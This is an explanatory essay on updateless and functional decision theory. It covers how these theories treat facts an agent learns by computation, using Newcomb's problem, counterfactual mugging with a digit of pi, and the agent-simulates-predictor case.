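# Updateless decision theory and the facts an agent learns by thinking

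## What do updateless and functional decision theory say, and why do computed facts trouble them?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. In most versions, the agent gives each outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), weights these numbers by the outcomes' probabilities, and picks the act with the highest sum (the expected utility). The versions differ over which probabilities to use, which depends on how much of the rest of the world the agent should imagine changing when it imagines taking an act. They all lead to the same act in ordinary choices, but to different acts when somebody has predicted the choice or when another agent reasons in the same way.

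Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are newer answers, developed largely outside academic philosophy, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and on the online forum LessWrong. Roughly, an agent that follows either theory acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to act before it learned certain facts. This idea is clear when the fact is how a coin landed, whether or not one finds it attractive. It is much less clear when the agent learns the fact by thinking, as it might learn a digit of pi, the output of a predictor's program, or its own upcoming choice. The digit of pi was always the same, and it is not obvious what "before" refers to.

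### Newcomb's problem and the twin Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares give in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take box B alone ("one-box") or both boxes ("two-box"). Before leaving, a predictor whose forecasts have been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she forecast that the agent would one-box.

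Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by what the act is evidence for. One-boxing is strong evidence that box B is full, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is strong evidence that box B is empty, so its expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by what it would cause, and the agent's choice cannot change what is already in box B. Whatever the probability that box B is full, two-boxing yields exactly $1,000 more, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves box B empty, so the CDT agent usually gets only $1,000.

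In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, which has no predictor, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in the same way, from the same considerations.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

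A CDT agent defects because defection pays her $1,000 more whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates because her cooperation is evidence that her twin cooperates too. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure, with the predictor's forecast corresponding to the twin's choice.

The case against CDT is not settled. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, reject it but describe it as the academic standard. Its defenders accept that one-boxers end up richer but deny that this makes them rational. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues this for a variant with two transparent boxes, where taking both guarantees an extra $1,000, even though most people who take both find only $1,000 in total. On this view, the predictor rewards irrationality, and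 that fully explains why one-boxers end up richer.

EDT also has problems, which is why the one-boxers wanted a new theory. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will refuse. The letter explains all this. Once an EDT agent receives the letter, paying is evidence that she has no termites, so she pays. But paying has no effect on whether she has termites, and only makes her someone to whom such letters are worth sending.

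### Choosing the output of a function

Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 if they compute 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone imagining that the sum came out differently would have to imagine both displays changing. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that an agent treat its own decision the same way, as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The twin computes the same function, and the predictor computes either that function or a good model of it. When the agent considers one-boxing, it supposes that the function returns "one-box" and that everything depending on the function changes to match.

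Side by side, the three theories differ in the quantity that the agent maximises:

EDT: E(V | Act = a, Obs = x)

CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here V is the utility, a is the act being evaluated, x is what the agent has observed, P is the agent's probabilities, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The notation do(…) marks an intervention, in which the agent sets one variable, recomputes everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the other variables unchanged. A CDT agent intervenes on its physical act, and the predictor's forecast is not downstream of that. An FDT agent intervenes on the output of its decision function, and both the act and the forecast are downstream. It therefore calculates the same figures as the EDT agent, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, and one-boxes. But termites are not downstream of anything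 the agent computes, so the FDT agent ignores the letter and keeps its $1,000.

The formulas also differ in how they use the observation x. In the first two, the agent conditions on x, while in the FDT formula x only picks out which output of the function is up for decision. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use the term "updatelessness" for this refusal to condition on observations. They point out that it is separate from the idea that an agent's choice settles what its twin does, since CDT could have an updateless version.

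All of this assumes that the graph is already given. There are worked-out methods for inferring a graph of physical causes from observation and experiment, but none for inferring how one computation depends on another. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. It was still open eight years later, when *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) described the notion of a deterministic algorithm returning something other than its actual output as "not yet mathematically well-defined".

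The gap matters to the dispute with CDT. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends two-boxing by way of the smoking lesion, an older puzzle in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Nearly everyone agrees that one may as well smoke. The paper then changes this case in small steps until it becomes Newcomb's problem. In one of these steps, the lesion affects the person's decision rule. The paper challenges one-boxers to name the point at which the advice should change. A functional decision theorist can answer that it changes once something in the world models the agent's reasoning, as a predictor does and a lesion does not. That seems to be the right kind of answer, but it is only as precise as the graph, which people so far draw by intuition.

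### Choosing a policy

UDT came first. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, starts from an agent that is a program with access to its own source code. It receives an input X, a string that contains all its memories and sense data, and must return an output Y. The world is also a program, which calls the agent as a subroutine, perhaps in several places. If the agent is unsure which program the world is, it has a list of candidates. An outcome is then a sequence E of execution histories, one for each candidate, and the utility function U ranks these sequences.

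What the agent needs is some way of telling how the programs would run if it returned Y. Dai calls this the agent's "mathematical intuition" and leaves it as a black box. In the notation of McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs run as E describes if the agent returns Y on input X. The original theory, UDT 1.0, picks the output with the highest value of

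EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

The agent never discards the worlds that conflict with its input, X. It uses X only to identify which output it is choosing. A world in which it never receives X therefore keeps its full weight in the sum, and if somebody in that world is predicting what the agent would do on X, the choice makes a difference there.

Dai soon found that an agent using UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself, because the theory chooses one output at a time. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates this with a coin flip. The agent sees how the coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but it gets nothing if its choice differs from the one it would have made had the coin landed the other way. The best policy is to take the $20 either way. But suppose the agent thinks it would have taken the $10 with probability q had the coin landed the other way, and that its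 present choice doesn't affect this. Then the expected value of taking the $10 is 10q, and that of taking the $20 is 20(1 − q), so the agent takes the $10 if q is above two thirds. It may well reason the same way for the other outcome, and would then get only $10 however the coin landed.

UDT 1.1 repairs this by choosing everything at once. The agent considers each mapping f from possible inputs to outputs (a policy), and finds the one with the highest value of

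EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E).

The agent looks up its actual input X only after choosing the policy f, and then returns f(X). The maximisation does not involve X, and McAllister notes that the agent needs to do it only once. Here it selects "Take $20 whatever the coin shows" from the list of policies.

Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they also prefer a form of FDT that ranges over policies, which brings the two theories close together. The theories differ in how they work out what follows from a policy. FDT uses interventions on a graph, while Dai, according to a remark by Soares quoted on LessWrong, hopes for something closer to EDT, in which the agent conditions on its choice under uncertainty about logic.

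### Counterfactual mugging

UDT and EDT agree on Newcomb's problem but disagree on a puzzle that Nesov (2009) introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging*. A perfectly honest and reliable predictor tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks for $100. Had the coin come up heads, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if the agent is one that hands over the $100 on tails. The deal will not be repeated. Should the agent pay?

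The policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950 under the prior, the agent's probabilities before it learned how the coin landed. Once the agent has updated on tails, paying is worth −$100. Refusing is worth nothing in either case. CDT and EDT agents refuse because they evaluate the act by their updated beliefs. A UDT agent pays because it evaluates the policy by the prior.

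Almost nobody disputes that an agent who could bind itself in advance should do so. A decision theory is reflectively consistent if an agent using it would not want to replace it with another. CDT and EDT are not, because an agent that expects to meet Nesov's predictor and knows it will refuse to pay has a reason to rewrite itself into one that pays. According to LessWrong, an EDT agent would bind itself at any time until it sees the coin, while a CDT agent would do so only before the predictor scans it, because a later commitment cannot causally affect a scan that already exists. Soares and Fallenstein add that a CDT agent that rewrites itself does well in problems that begin after the rewriting but still does badly in those that began earlier, so it does not become a UDT agent.

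Whether the agent should pay if it made no commitment is a harder question, because it knows that the coin landed tails and that it won't get the $10,000. One argument for paying uses a symmetrical version of the case, which LessWrong credits to Chris Leong and a user called cousin_it. Here the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays nets $9,900 either way, and one that always refuses gets nothing. This shows that it can be costly to ignore what one would have done if the coin had landed differently, but not quite that one should pay in Nesov's case, where an agent that pays on tails ends up $100 poorer.

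The verdict also depends on the prior more than the calculation suggests. A reader of Nesov's post imagined an opposite predictor, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay. The policy of paying gains $4,950 in expectation if the agent meets Nesov's predictor and forgoes $10,000 if it meets the opposite one. Paying is therefore the best policy only if the opposite predictor is less than about half as likely as the original. An updateless agent cannot settle this by observing which predictor it has met, so it needs a prior that it can trust to give the right odds.

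### Uncertainty about logical facts

For a coin there plainly is one. Nesov even stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so it could never have physically landed heads in any sense that matters. But the agent could not have worked this out by thinking, and before the toss one half was the sensible probability.

The coin can be replaced with a calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program we know but whose output we do not. We may be unsure of the output because a coin toss determined the input and we did not see it. This is uncertainty about an empirical fact, which we can learn only by observing the world. Or we may be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, and we have not done the calculation. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a logical fact. Mathematics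 or a program's code already fixes such a fact, and we could learn it by thinking alone.

Ordinary probability theory allows uncertainty about facts an agent learns by observation, but not about facts it could learn by thinking alone. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the 87,653rd digit is a 7", in the logical sense that the first can't be true while the second is false. So anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must already be certain of the digit. The theory describes reasoners who have drawn every consequence of what they know. Their prior gives each logical fact a probability of 0 or 1 from the start, so there is no earlier state, in which they were still uncertain about these facts, from which to evaluate a policy.

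Real agents do have such states, because they think slowly. But UDT treats a computed fact, meaning a logical fact that the agent has worked out, differently from an observation. An observation is the input X, which the formula for UDT 1.1 keeps out of the evaluation, whereas a computed fact becomes part of M. The agent has to calculate to find the best policy, and calculating changes M. If it doesn't calculate, it cannot tell a good policy from a bad one, but if it calculates freely, it has updated on whatever it found, and the definition doesn't specify where it should stop.

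Dai said in the original post that how to handle logical uncertainty was an open problem and that the black box was a placeholder. Garrabrant and colleagues have since made progress on the box by constructing a logical inductor, an algorithm that gives evolving probabilities to mathematical statements, like prices in a market that no efficient trader can exploit. However, a logical inductor does not make decisions, and its probabilities keep changing as it runs, so an agent that uses them as its prior must still choose which stage of the run to take them from. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), fourteen years after the original post, Dai listed logical updatelessness (being updateless about logical facts as well as empirical ones) among the problems still unsolved, and was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track.

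### Three kinds of computed fact

Computed facts do not all make the same trouble. It depends on how the fact is connected with the choice.

Some computed facts only determine the payoffs. For example, Nesov's predictor could use the 10,000th digit of pi instead of a coin toss, and ask for $100 if the digit is even. The agent's choice doesn't affect the digit, just as it wouldn't affect a coin toss. But it is unclear whether an agent that has worked out the digit should still act on its earlier fifty-fifty odds, and whether those odds were ever as legitimate as a fair coin's.

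Other computed facts concern what a predictor or a copy does. Soares and Fallenstein retell a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human has heard this and writes 9, confident that the agent will foresee it and settle for 1. The agent simulates the human and writes 1, since anything higher would leave it with nothing. The human gets $9 and the agent gets $1, even though the agent is the better predictor. Given the 9, the agent's reply is hard to fault. But the human wrote 9 only because of how the agent could be expected to respond, and the agent overlooked this when it treated the 9 as settled, like a digit of pi.

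An agent may also learn facts about its own choice. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent that can take $1 or $100 and is certain, say because it has examined its own code, that it will take the $1. An EDT agent evaluates an act by conditioning on it, but it cannot condition on an act with probability zero. It therefore cannot evaluate taking the $100, so it takes the $1, as it was certain it would. The agent still prefers the $1 if its only doubt is that a cosmic ray might strike its circuits and make it take the $100. It would then need a $1,000 check-up, so taking the $100 is evidence of a net loss of $900. An FDT agent avoids the problem by supposing that its function returns "$100". But if the function in fact returns "$1", this is a logical counterfactual, a supposition that a logical fact is other than it is, and FDT needs a theory of what else would then be true.

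The boundary between the last two kinds is not sharp. For an agent facing an exact copy, computing what the copy will do is the same as computing what the agent itself will do. With a 99% predictor, or a twin who is merely similar, the two facts differ slightly, and how much they differ again depends on the graph that nobody yet knows how to draw.

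## Should an agent pay when the coin toss is a digit of pi?

A UDT agent pays in counterfactual mugging because it chooses its policy by a prior that gives heads and tails equal odds. Half a year after posing the puzzle, Nesov (2009) replaced the coin with a logical fact, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. An odd 10,000th decimal digit of pi counts as heads and an even one as tails, and the other terms are the same. The predictor reports that the digit is 8, which is even, and so asks for $100. Nesov calls this logical counterfactual mugging, and a fact used in place of the coin is a logical coin.

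If the agent cannot calculate the digit, the change makes little difference. One half still seems a sensible probability, and the policy of paying is again worth $4,950. The problem arises when the agent can calculate the digit. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, Slepnev (2012) discusses a version in which somebody must choose the agent's decision procedure before the digit can be calculated, but the agent will be able to calculate it by the time the predictor asks for payment. Slepnev writes that the agent might as well then be asked to pay because 2 + 2 = 4.

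### Paperclips and staples

Slepnev was responding to a puzzle in Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). One agent wants as many paperclips as possible, and another wants as many staples as possible. The predictor calculates the millionth digit of pi, which determines both what the universe can produce and which agent controls it.

| | Digit is odd | Digit is even |
|---|---|---|
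| Who has control | paperclip maximiser | staple maximiser |
| What the universe can produce | 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples | 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples |

The paperclip maximiser has checked the digit and found that it is odd. The staple maximiser now asks for control of the universe, arguing that the two would have agreed to swap before either knew the digit. It is right that swapping had the higher expected value then. If each kept whatever control it got, the paperclip maximiser could expect 0.5 × 10^10 = 5 × 10^9 paperclips. If each handed control to the other, it could expect 0.5 × 10^20 = 5 × 10^19, ten billion times as many. But now that the paperclip maximiser knows the digit is odd, it gets 10^10 paperclips by keeping control and none by handing it over.

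Before they know the digit, the paperclip maximiser and the staple maximiser are in a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma, and both gain if both cooperate. Once they know it, the agent in control has nothing to gain from the other. As Nesov remarked in the discussion, learning the digit therefore seems to make the problem worse for them whether it is odd or even. Unlike the mugging, Dai's case also requires the assumption that the staple maximiser would have swapped if the digit had been even. Otherwise the paperclip maximiser has no reason to swap.

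Dai leaves the puzzle open. If the staple maximiser is right, it is unclear how far the principle extends, since one could also ask what deal the agents would have made before they knew the first digit of pi, or that 1 + 1 = 2. If the staple maximiser is wrong, it is unclear whether the agents should have agreed to swap even while they were ignorant. Dai compares the agents to two people who are building an AI together and want different things from it. They could fix the weight of each person's goals now, while they don't know how powerful the AI will be or how efficiently it will serve each goal. Or they could let the AI set the weights later, when it knows more and one of them may have lost any bargaining power.

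### What a designer would build

The main argument for paying comes from reflective consistency. Slepnev imagines an AI that has to write a successor program, which will face the logical mugging. The successor can calculate the digit but the AI cannot, and the AI gets the winnings. The AI only has to decide whether the successor pays when asked, which amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that considers odd and even equally likely accepts the bet, so it writes a successor that pays despite having a proof that the digit is even.

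An AI that expects to meet the predictor is in the same position towards its later self. If it would refuse to pay after doing the calculation, it has a reason to rewrite itself beforehand, so it is not reflectively consistent. Slepnev concluded that a consistent AI would need a permanent "logical prior", a set of early odds on mathematical statements that it keeps using after proving or refuting them. He found this startling because such an AI would accept bargains that help copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

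In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), Slepnev adds that the same AI should still calculate the digit if somebody offers it an ordinary bet on the answer, because knowing the answer can only help there. The AI has to use the result in the bet but disregard it in the mugging.

Nesov objected that the predictor asks for money only if the digit is even, so the instruction to pay when asked can only lose $100. He argued that an agent that sees how a coin landed learns which of two situations it is in, and both still count towards the value of its policy. But an agent that calculates the digit learns that one of the situations does not exist, so that situation should not count. Slepnev first agreed that this defeated his argument, then changed his mind. Dai asked what Nesov would do if the predictor explained everything before he could calculate the digit, and offered to replace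 him with an agent that would hand over control. Given the odds he had at that moment, accepting would multiply the expected number of paperclips by ten billion. Nesov could not say what was wrong with accepting, and ended up unsure what the right decision was. Dai's argument seems stronger, because Nesov's objection depends on the value of the digit, which the AI doesn't know when it writes its successor.

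But the argument covers only facts that the designer did not know. Somebody who knows the first digit of pi has no reason to build an agent that pays on the chance that the digit is different. One comment on Dai's post suggests using the designer's knowledge as the cut-off, so that an AI acts on whatever logical uncertainty its programmer had. That would answer Dai's question about how far to go, but two agents with the same knowledge might then have to choose differently because their programmers knew different things. The cut-off also doesn't help with an agent that has no designer, made no commitment and already knows the digit. One could instead update on every computed fact and accept that agents will sometimes want to rewrite themselves.

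Abram Demski, who has worked on logical uncertainty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questions whether updateless agents are reflectively consistent. He points out that nobody has proved that a UDT agent would not want to rewrite itself (*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, 2024). He suspects that it often would, because an agent with a broad prior gives weight to a lot of nonsense and could see that it should update on some of it.

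Demski also imagines a predictor that comes back every week to ask for another $100 because of the same digit. Had the digit been different, it would have paid $10,000 every week. A UDT agent never changes its odds for the digit, so it judges the hundredth payment as worthwhile as the first. Demski expects that many people who would pay once would feel foolish by then, and more so for a digit of pi than for a coin. This only appeals to intuition, but it shows what a permanent logical prior would commit an agent to.

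### An outcome that was never possible

The obvious difference from a coin is that the coin could have landed the other way, whereas the digit could not have been odd. Leong (2020), in *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty*, replies that a deterministic coin could not have landed the other way either, but accepts that some difference remains. Two complete and consistent worlds fit what the agent knows about the coin, one for each outcome, but only one fits what it knows about the digit. The agent hasn't noticed the contradiction in the world where the digit is odd because it hasn't calculated enough.

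Suppose the digit is odd. To decide whether to pay out $10,000, the predictor must work out whether the agent would have handed over $100 if the digit had been even. Ordinary logic can't settle this, because anything follows from a false premise. "If the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both true.

In Nesov's solution, the predictor changes the result of one step in the agent's program. When the program calls a procedure that calculates whether the digit is odd, the predictor replaces the result with the wrong answer, then runs the rest of the program unchanged. With a coin, it would instead replace the agent's record of how the coin landed with the opposite result.

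The surgery is straightforward if everything the agent knows about the digit comes from that one procedure. Dai asked whether Nesov would still pay if the fact were that 0 is even, and how the predictor would then work out the opposite case. Nesov replied that such facts are spread much more widely through a mind, which makes the surgery harder but not different in kind. Dai thought there was no objective answer to what an agent would do if 1 were even, so the result depends on how somebody happened to write the predictor's program. An agent that knew this program would rewrite itself in whatever way earned the reward. Dai concluded that no decision theory can be reflectively consistent if it must handle every problem of this sort.

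Dai also noticed that the surgery gives the agent a more ordinary reason to pay. If the agent calculates that the digit is even, then either the digit is even, or the agent is the edited copy that the predictor is running and the digit is really odd. It cannot tell which, so it should act as if it did not know the digit. On this account the agent doesn't need to care about impossible worlds, because it is only uncertain about which program it is.

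Leong prefers a predictor that tells a simulated agent that the digit is even and observes what it does. UDT already treats an agent as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and a program returns an output whether its input is true or false. But an agent that can calculate the digit can also detect the false statement. If it pays only when its own calculation confirms what the predictor says, it will refuse in the simulation and the predictor will not reward it. To earn the $10,000 when the digit is odd, the agent must pay when told "even", despite having calculated that the digit is odd.

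A card game by Scott Garrabrant, which LessWrong lists as a variant of *Counterfactual Mugging*, avoids these difficulties. Player A receives a high or low card and may show it. Player B, who can predict how A plays but cannot see the card unless she shows it, then states an honest probability p that it is high, and A loses p² dollars. If A always shows a low card, she loses nothing on it, but B then knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 on a high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, B says one half and she loses 25 cents each time. A should therefore hide a low card, even though showing it would save her 25 cents on that hand, because a policy of hiding low cards reduces her loss on a high card from $1 to 25 cents.

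In a comment on Leong's post, Demski adds that the card could come from a pseudorandom number generator that neither player can predict. Which card A receives is then a logical fact, but B only has to reason about A's strategy, not about an impossible world. Leong replies that in a single game A has no real reason to hide the card unless B is a powerful predictor. That is true, but the mugging assumes such a predictor too. The game suggests that it can make sense to pay for the sake of an outcome that was never possible. It does not show what odds the agent should give that outcome, because the rules make the two cards equally likely.

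### Whose ignorance sets the odds?

In *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski considers a logical coin that depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. The agent should disregard enough mathematics to be willing to pay, but not so much that it no longer understands the deal. The partial tests for whether a number is prime all fall between these two extremes, and he sees no natural way to decide which of them the agent should disregard.

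Whether the agent pays can depend on which mathematical facts it takes into account. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 because a certain number near 10^100 is not prime, but would have paid $10,000 if it had been. Paying is then the better policy if the agent's probability that the number is prime is above 1 in 101. About 1 in 230 numbers of this size is prime, so an agent that knows only the size refuses. If it also considers that the number is odd, the probability doubles to 1 in 115, and it still refuses. If it then checks that the number is not divisible by 3, the probability rises to about 1 in 77, and it pays. If it next finds that the number is divisible by 7, the probability drops to zero, and it refuses again. Each of these checks is easy, and none is an obvious place to stop. This problem is hard to see with a digit of pi because the agent can learn little about the digit without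 calculating it, so the probability stays at one half until the calculation is done.

One reader of Demski's post suggested that the agent should ask how the predictor came to choose the mathematical fact, instead of going by its own former ignorance of mathematics. Suppose the predictor says that it would have paid $100 if the second prime number were 4, and now asks for $1. It would be artificial for the agent to imagine not knowing that the second prime is 3, but the agent really is uncertain about how the predictor came to choose this fact.

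Nesov's post contains a similar idea, that choosing the digit's position at random is exactly analogous to tossing a coin. According to a comment on Dai's puzzle, the paperclip maximiser should hand over control if the predictor picked the position with a quantum coin. If the predictor instead searched for a position where the digit is odd, the answer depends on why it was looking for an odd digit.

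In the discussion of Demski's post, the reply was that reflective consistency requires the agent to use its own prior. An agent that does this already behaves in every situation as it would want to, so it has no reason to change. If it used the predictor's odds, it might give up $10 for $1 million in a world it had always considered very improbable, only because the predictor considered that world likely. The reader largely accepted this and agreed that one probably shouldn't pay over the second prime. But the predictor's thinking also matters. The reader described a predictor that searches for complicated false statements and says it would have paid if they had been true. The agent may be unsure about each statement, but it will always be the one that pays, so it should refuse.

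These positions are compatible if the agent's prior also covers how predictors choose their statements. An agent that knows a predictor's search is rigged can give low odds to every statement the search turns up, however plausible the mathematics looks. If the search is fair and selects true statements as often as false ones, paying could be part of a policy that does well on average, even when the statement is as absurd as "P and not P".

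Slepnev argued that about half of all logical coins fall each way, so an agent with a reasonable prior over predictors should always pay. Nesov replied that this changes the question, because the agent is then cooperating with agents in other muggings, whereas the puzzle concerned a single digit. The disagreement is hard to settle by argument because it is about what the problem includes. Moreover, if the odds come from how the predictor chose its question, they concern an empirical fact, which makes the logical coin an ordinary one. Slepnev answered by imagining a predictor hard-wired to use the millionth digit of pi. Unless one asks where that predictor came from, there is no uncertainty about its choice of question, so the odds can come only from the agent's former ignorance of the digit.

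### Can the agent know that the digit is hard to compute?

So far, the agent has known, when choosing a policy, that it could not compute the digit. In the discussion of Demski's post, Slepnev built a small model to see whether an agent could know this. The agent and the predictor both reason by searching for proofs. The agent can find only short proofs, while the predictor can find medium-length ones. Medium-length proofs are enough to simulate the agent completely, and this fact has a short proof. Determining how the coin landed takes a long proof.

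If the coin is true, the predictor asks for $100. If it is false, the predictor pays $10,000, provided there is a medium-length proof of "if the coin is true, the agent pays". For each action, the agent looks for short proofs of what it would receive if the coin is true and if it is false. It adds the two amounts, giving both outcomes equal weight, and takes the action with the highest total it has found. The argument that it pays has four steps.

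1. Since the predictor can simulate the agent, there is a short proof that paying yields −$100 if the coin is true and $10,000 if it is false, a total of $9,900.
2. Refusing could beat this only if the agent refused and still received the $10,000. That would require a medium-length proof of "if the coin is true, the agent pays".
3. But if the agent refuses, there is also a medium-length proof that it refuses.
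4. Together, these would make a medium-length proof that the coin is false. Working out the coin takes a long proof, so this is impossible, and the agent pays.

Slepnev saw a serious flaw in this apparent success for updatelessness. The fourth step relies on the coin being hard. We know that it is because we set up the model, but the agent does not. For all it can prove, there might be a medium-length proof that the coin is false. Since anything follows from a false premise, there would then also be a medium-length proof of "if the coin is true, the agent pays", whatever the agent does, and the predictor would reward every agent. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove at least that no medium-length proof in its own system leads to a contradiction, and short proofs cannot establish that. So the agent pays only because it finds nothing definite about what happens if it refuses.

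Slepnev took this to be the main problem with logical coins in general. An agent too weak to compute the coin's result is also too weak to prove that the result is hard to compute. It always has to allow that a little more reasoning might reveal the result, so it cannot treat the coin as separate from its reasoning about its own choice.

Demski replied that the agent might not need a proof and could rely on the prices of a logical inductor instead. From experience with similar problems, or from cryptographers' assumptions about which calculations are hard, the agent might become confident that this coin's digit is hard to calculate too. Without such grounds, it is surely right to give some probability to the digit being easy to calculate. Slepnev conceded that this might work. The agent could then spend a short, fixed time choosing a successor that its logical inductor expects to do well,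 and run that successor. The successor would pay in the mugging but would calculate the digit if offered an ordinary bet.

This seems to be the right answer to the model, since people rely all the time on calculations being hard without being able to prove that they are. It leaves open how long the agent should think before it chooses. Demski pointed out that a logical inductor's early prices can be quite bad, and the chosen successor may then be terrible. Under policy selection, his own version of the idea, the agent pays if it chooses its policy before the inductor has settled the digit.

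### A version in which paying always wins

In all these cases, the agent that pays loses $100, and only the odds it gives to the other outcome can justify paying. The symmetrical version of the mugging, which Leong calls the counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, removes the need for odds. With a digit of pi in place of the coin, the predictor truthfully tells the agent whether the digit is odd or even, and rewards it if it would also have paid when told the opposite. As with the coin, always paying nets $9,900 and never paying nets nothing. An agent that pays only if its own calculation confirms the predictor's statement does worst. It pays $100 and gets no reward, because it would have refused to pay if the statement had been false.

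Demski calls such cases "all-upside", because the agent gains from being updateless in the situation it is actually in. Newcomb's problem is another example. In "mixed-upside" cases such as counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to possible selves that the agent no longer believes in. The difference is especially important with a logical coin, because nobody knows the right odds and an all-upside choice doesn't depend on them. Leong's case therefore shows, as the mugging cannot, that an agent can be certain to lose money if it ignores what it would do on being told a statement just because it has calculated that the statement is false.

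Leong also argues that because one should pay here, one should pay in the logical mugging. Demski doubted this. Someone who refuses in the mugging can say that they pay in Leong's case because it leaves them better off in their actual situation. EDT agents refuse in the mugging, but even they would pay in Leong's case if they believed that their responses to the two statements were sufficiently correlated.

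Leong later sharpened the case in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. The predictor tosses a coin, predicts what the agent would have chosen had it landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. Then it explains all this and asks for $1. If it predicted that the agent would have refused, it does $1 million of damage.

One reader said they would refuse, because the other outcome doesn't exist and so nobody is there to be punished. Another replied that the predictor would have foreseen this refusal for the other outcome, so the damage would be real. Leong presents the case as an argument for continuing to care about worlds in which an observation went differently. But an agent that pays the $1 may care only about the damage to itself in the actual world, as long as it sees that its choices in the two cases are linked. It has no such reason to pay in the logical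 mugging, where the digit is already known to be even and paying the $100 gains it nothing.

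## What if the agent can compute the prediction before it chooses?

The digit of pi in the logical mugging stays the same whatever the agent would do. If a predictor is a program, its forecast is also a logical fact, but it depends on how the agent would choose. An agent with enough computing power can run the predictor's program and learn the forecast before it chooses. In Newcomb's problem, this ability can cost it almost a million dollars.

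The computer scientist Gary Drescher posed this problem, called Agent Simulates Predictor, and *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) quotes his statement of it. The predictor cannot simulate the agent in detail and instead relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent uses UDT and can simulate the predictor completely.

### Two programs

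Here 1 means one-boxing and 2 means two-boxing. The predictor looks for a short proof that the agent one-boxes. If it finds none, it predicts two-boxing.

```
predictor():
    for each proof of at most N steps:
        if it proves "agent() = 1", return 1
    return 2

agent():
    p = predictor()
    if p = 1: option 1 pays $1,000,000, option 2 pays $1,001,000
    if p = 2: option 1 pays $0, option 2 pays $1,000
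    return the option that pays more
```

The programs don't call each other in an endless loop, because the predictor reasons about the text of the agent's program and never runs it. The predictor doesn't need to know p either. Option 2 pays $1,000 more in both cases, so a short proof shows that the agent two-boxes. The predictor returns 2 and leaves box B empty, so the agent gets $1,000. When the agent runs the predictor, it sees a correct prediction and has no reason to think that two-boxing was a mistake.

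Other agents do better or worse against the same predictor:

| What the agent does | Forecast | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| computes the forecast, then takes the better option | two-box | $1,000 |
| computes the forecast, then one-boxes regardless | one-box | $1,000,000 |
| one-boxes without computing anything | one-box | $1,000,000 |
| computes the forecast, then does the opposite | two-box | $0 |

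The last agent gets nothing because a forecast of one-boxing would make it two-box, so no valid proof that it one-boxes can be short enough for the predictor to find. The second agent shows that computing the forecast does no harm. The first agent loses because its choice depends on the forecast.

UDT was supposed to avoid this kind of mistake, but it only sets aside what the agent observes. The agent learns this prediction by computing it while evaluating its policies. Once the agent assigns the prediction probability 1, that probability stays the same whichever policy it considers, so two-boxing looks $1,000 better.

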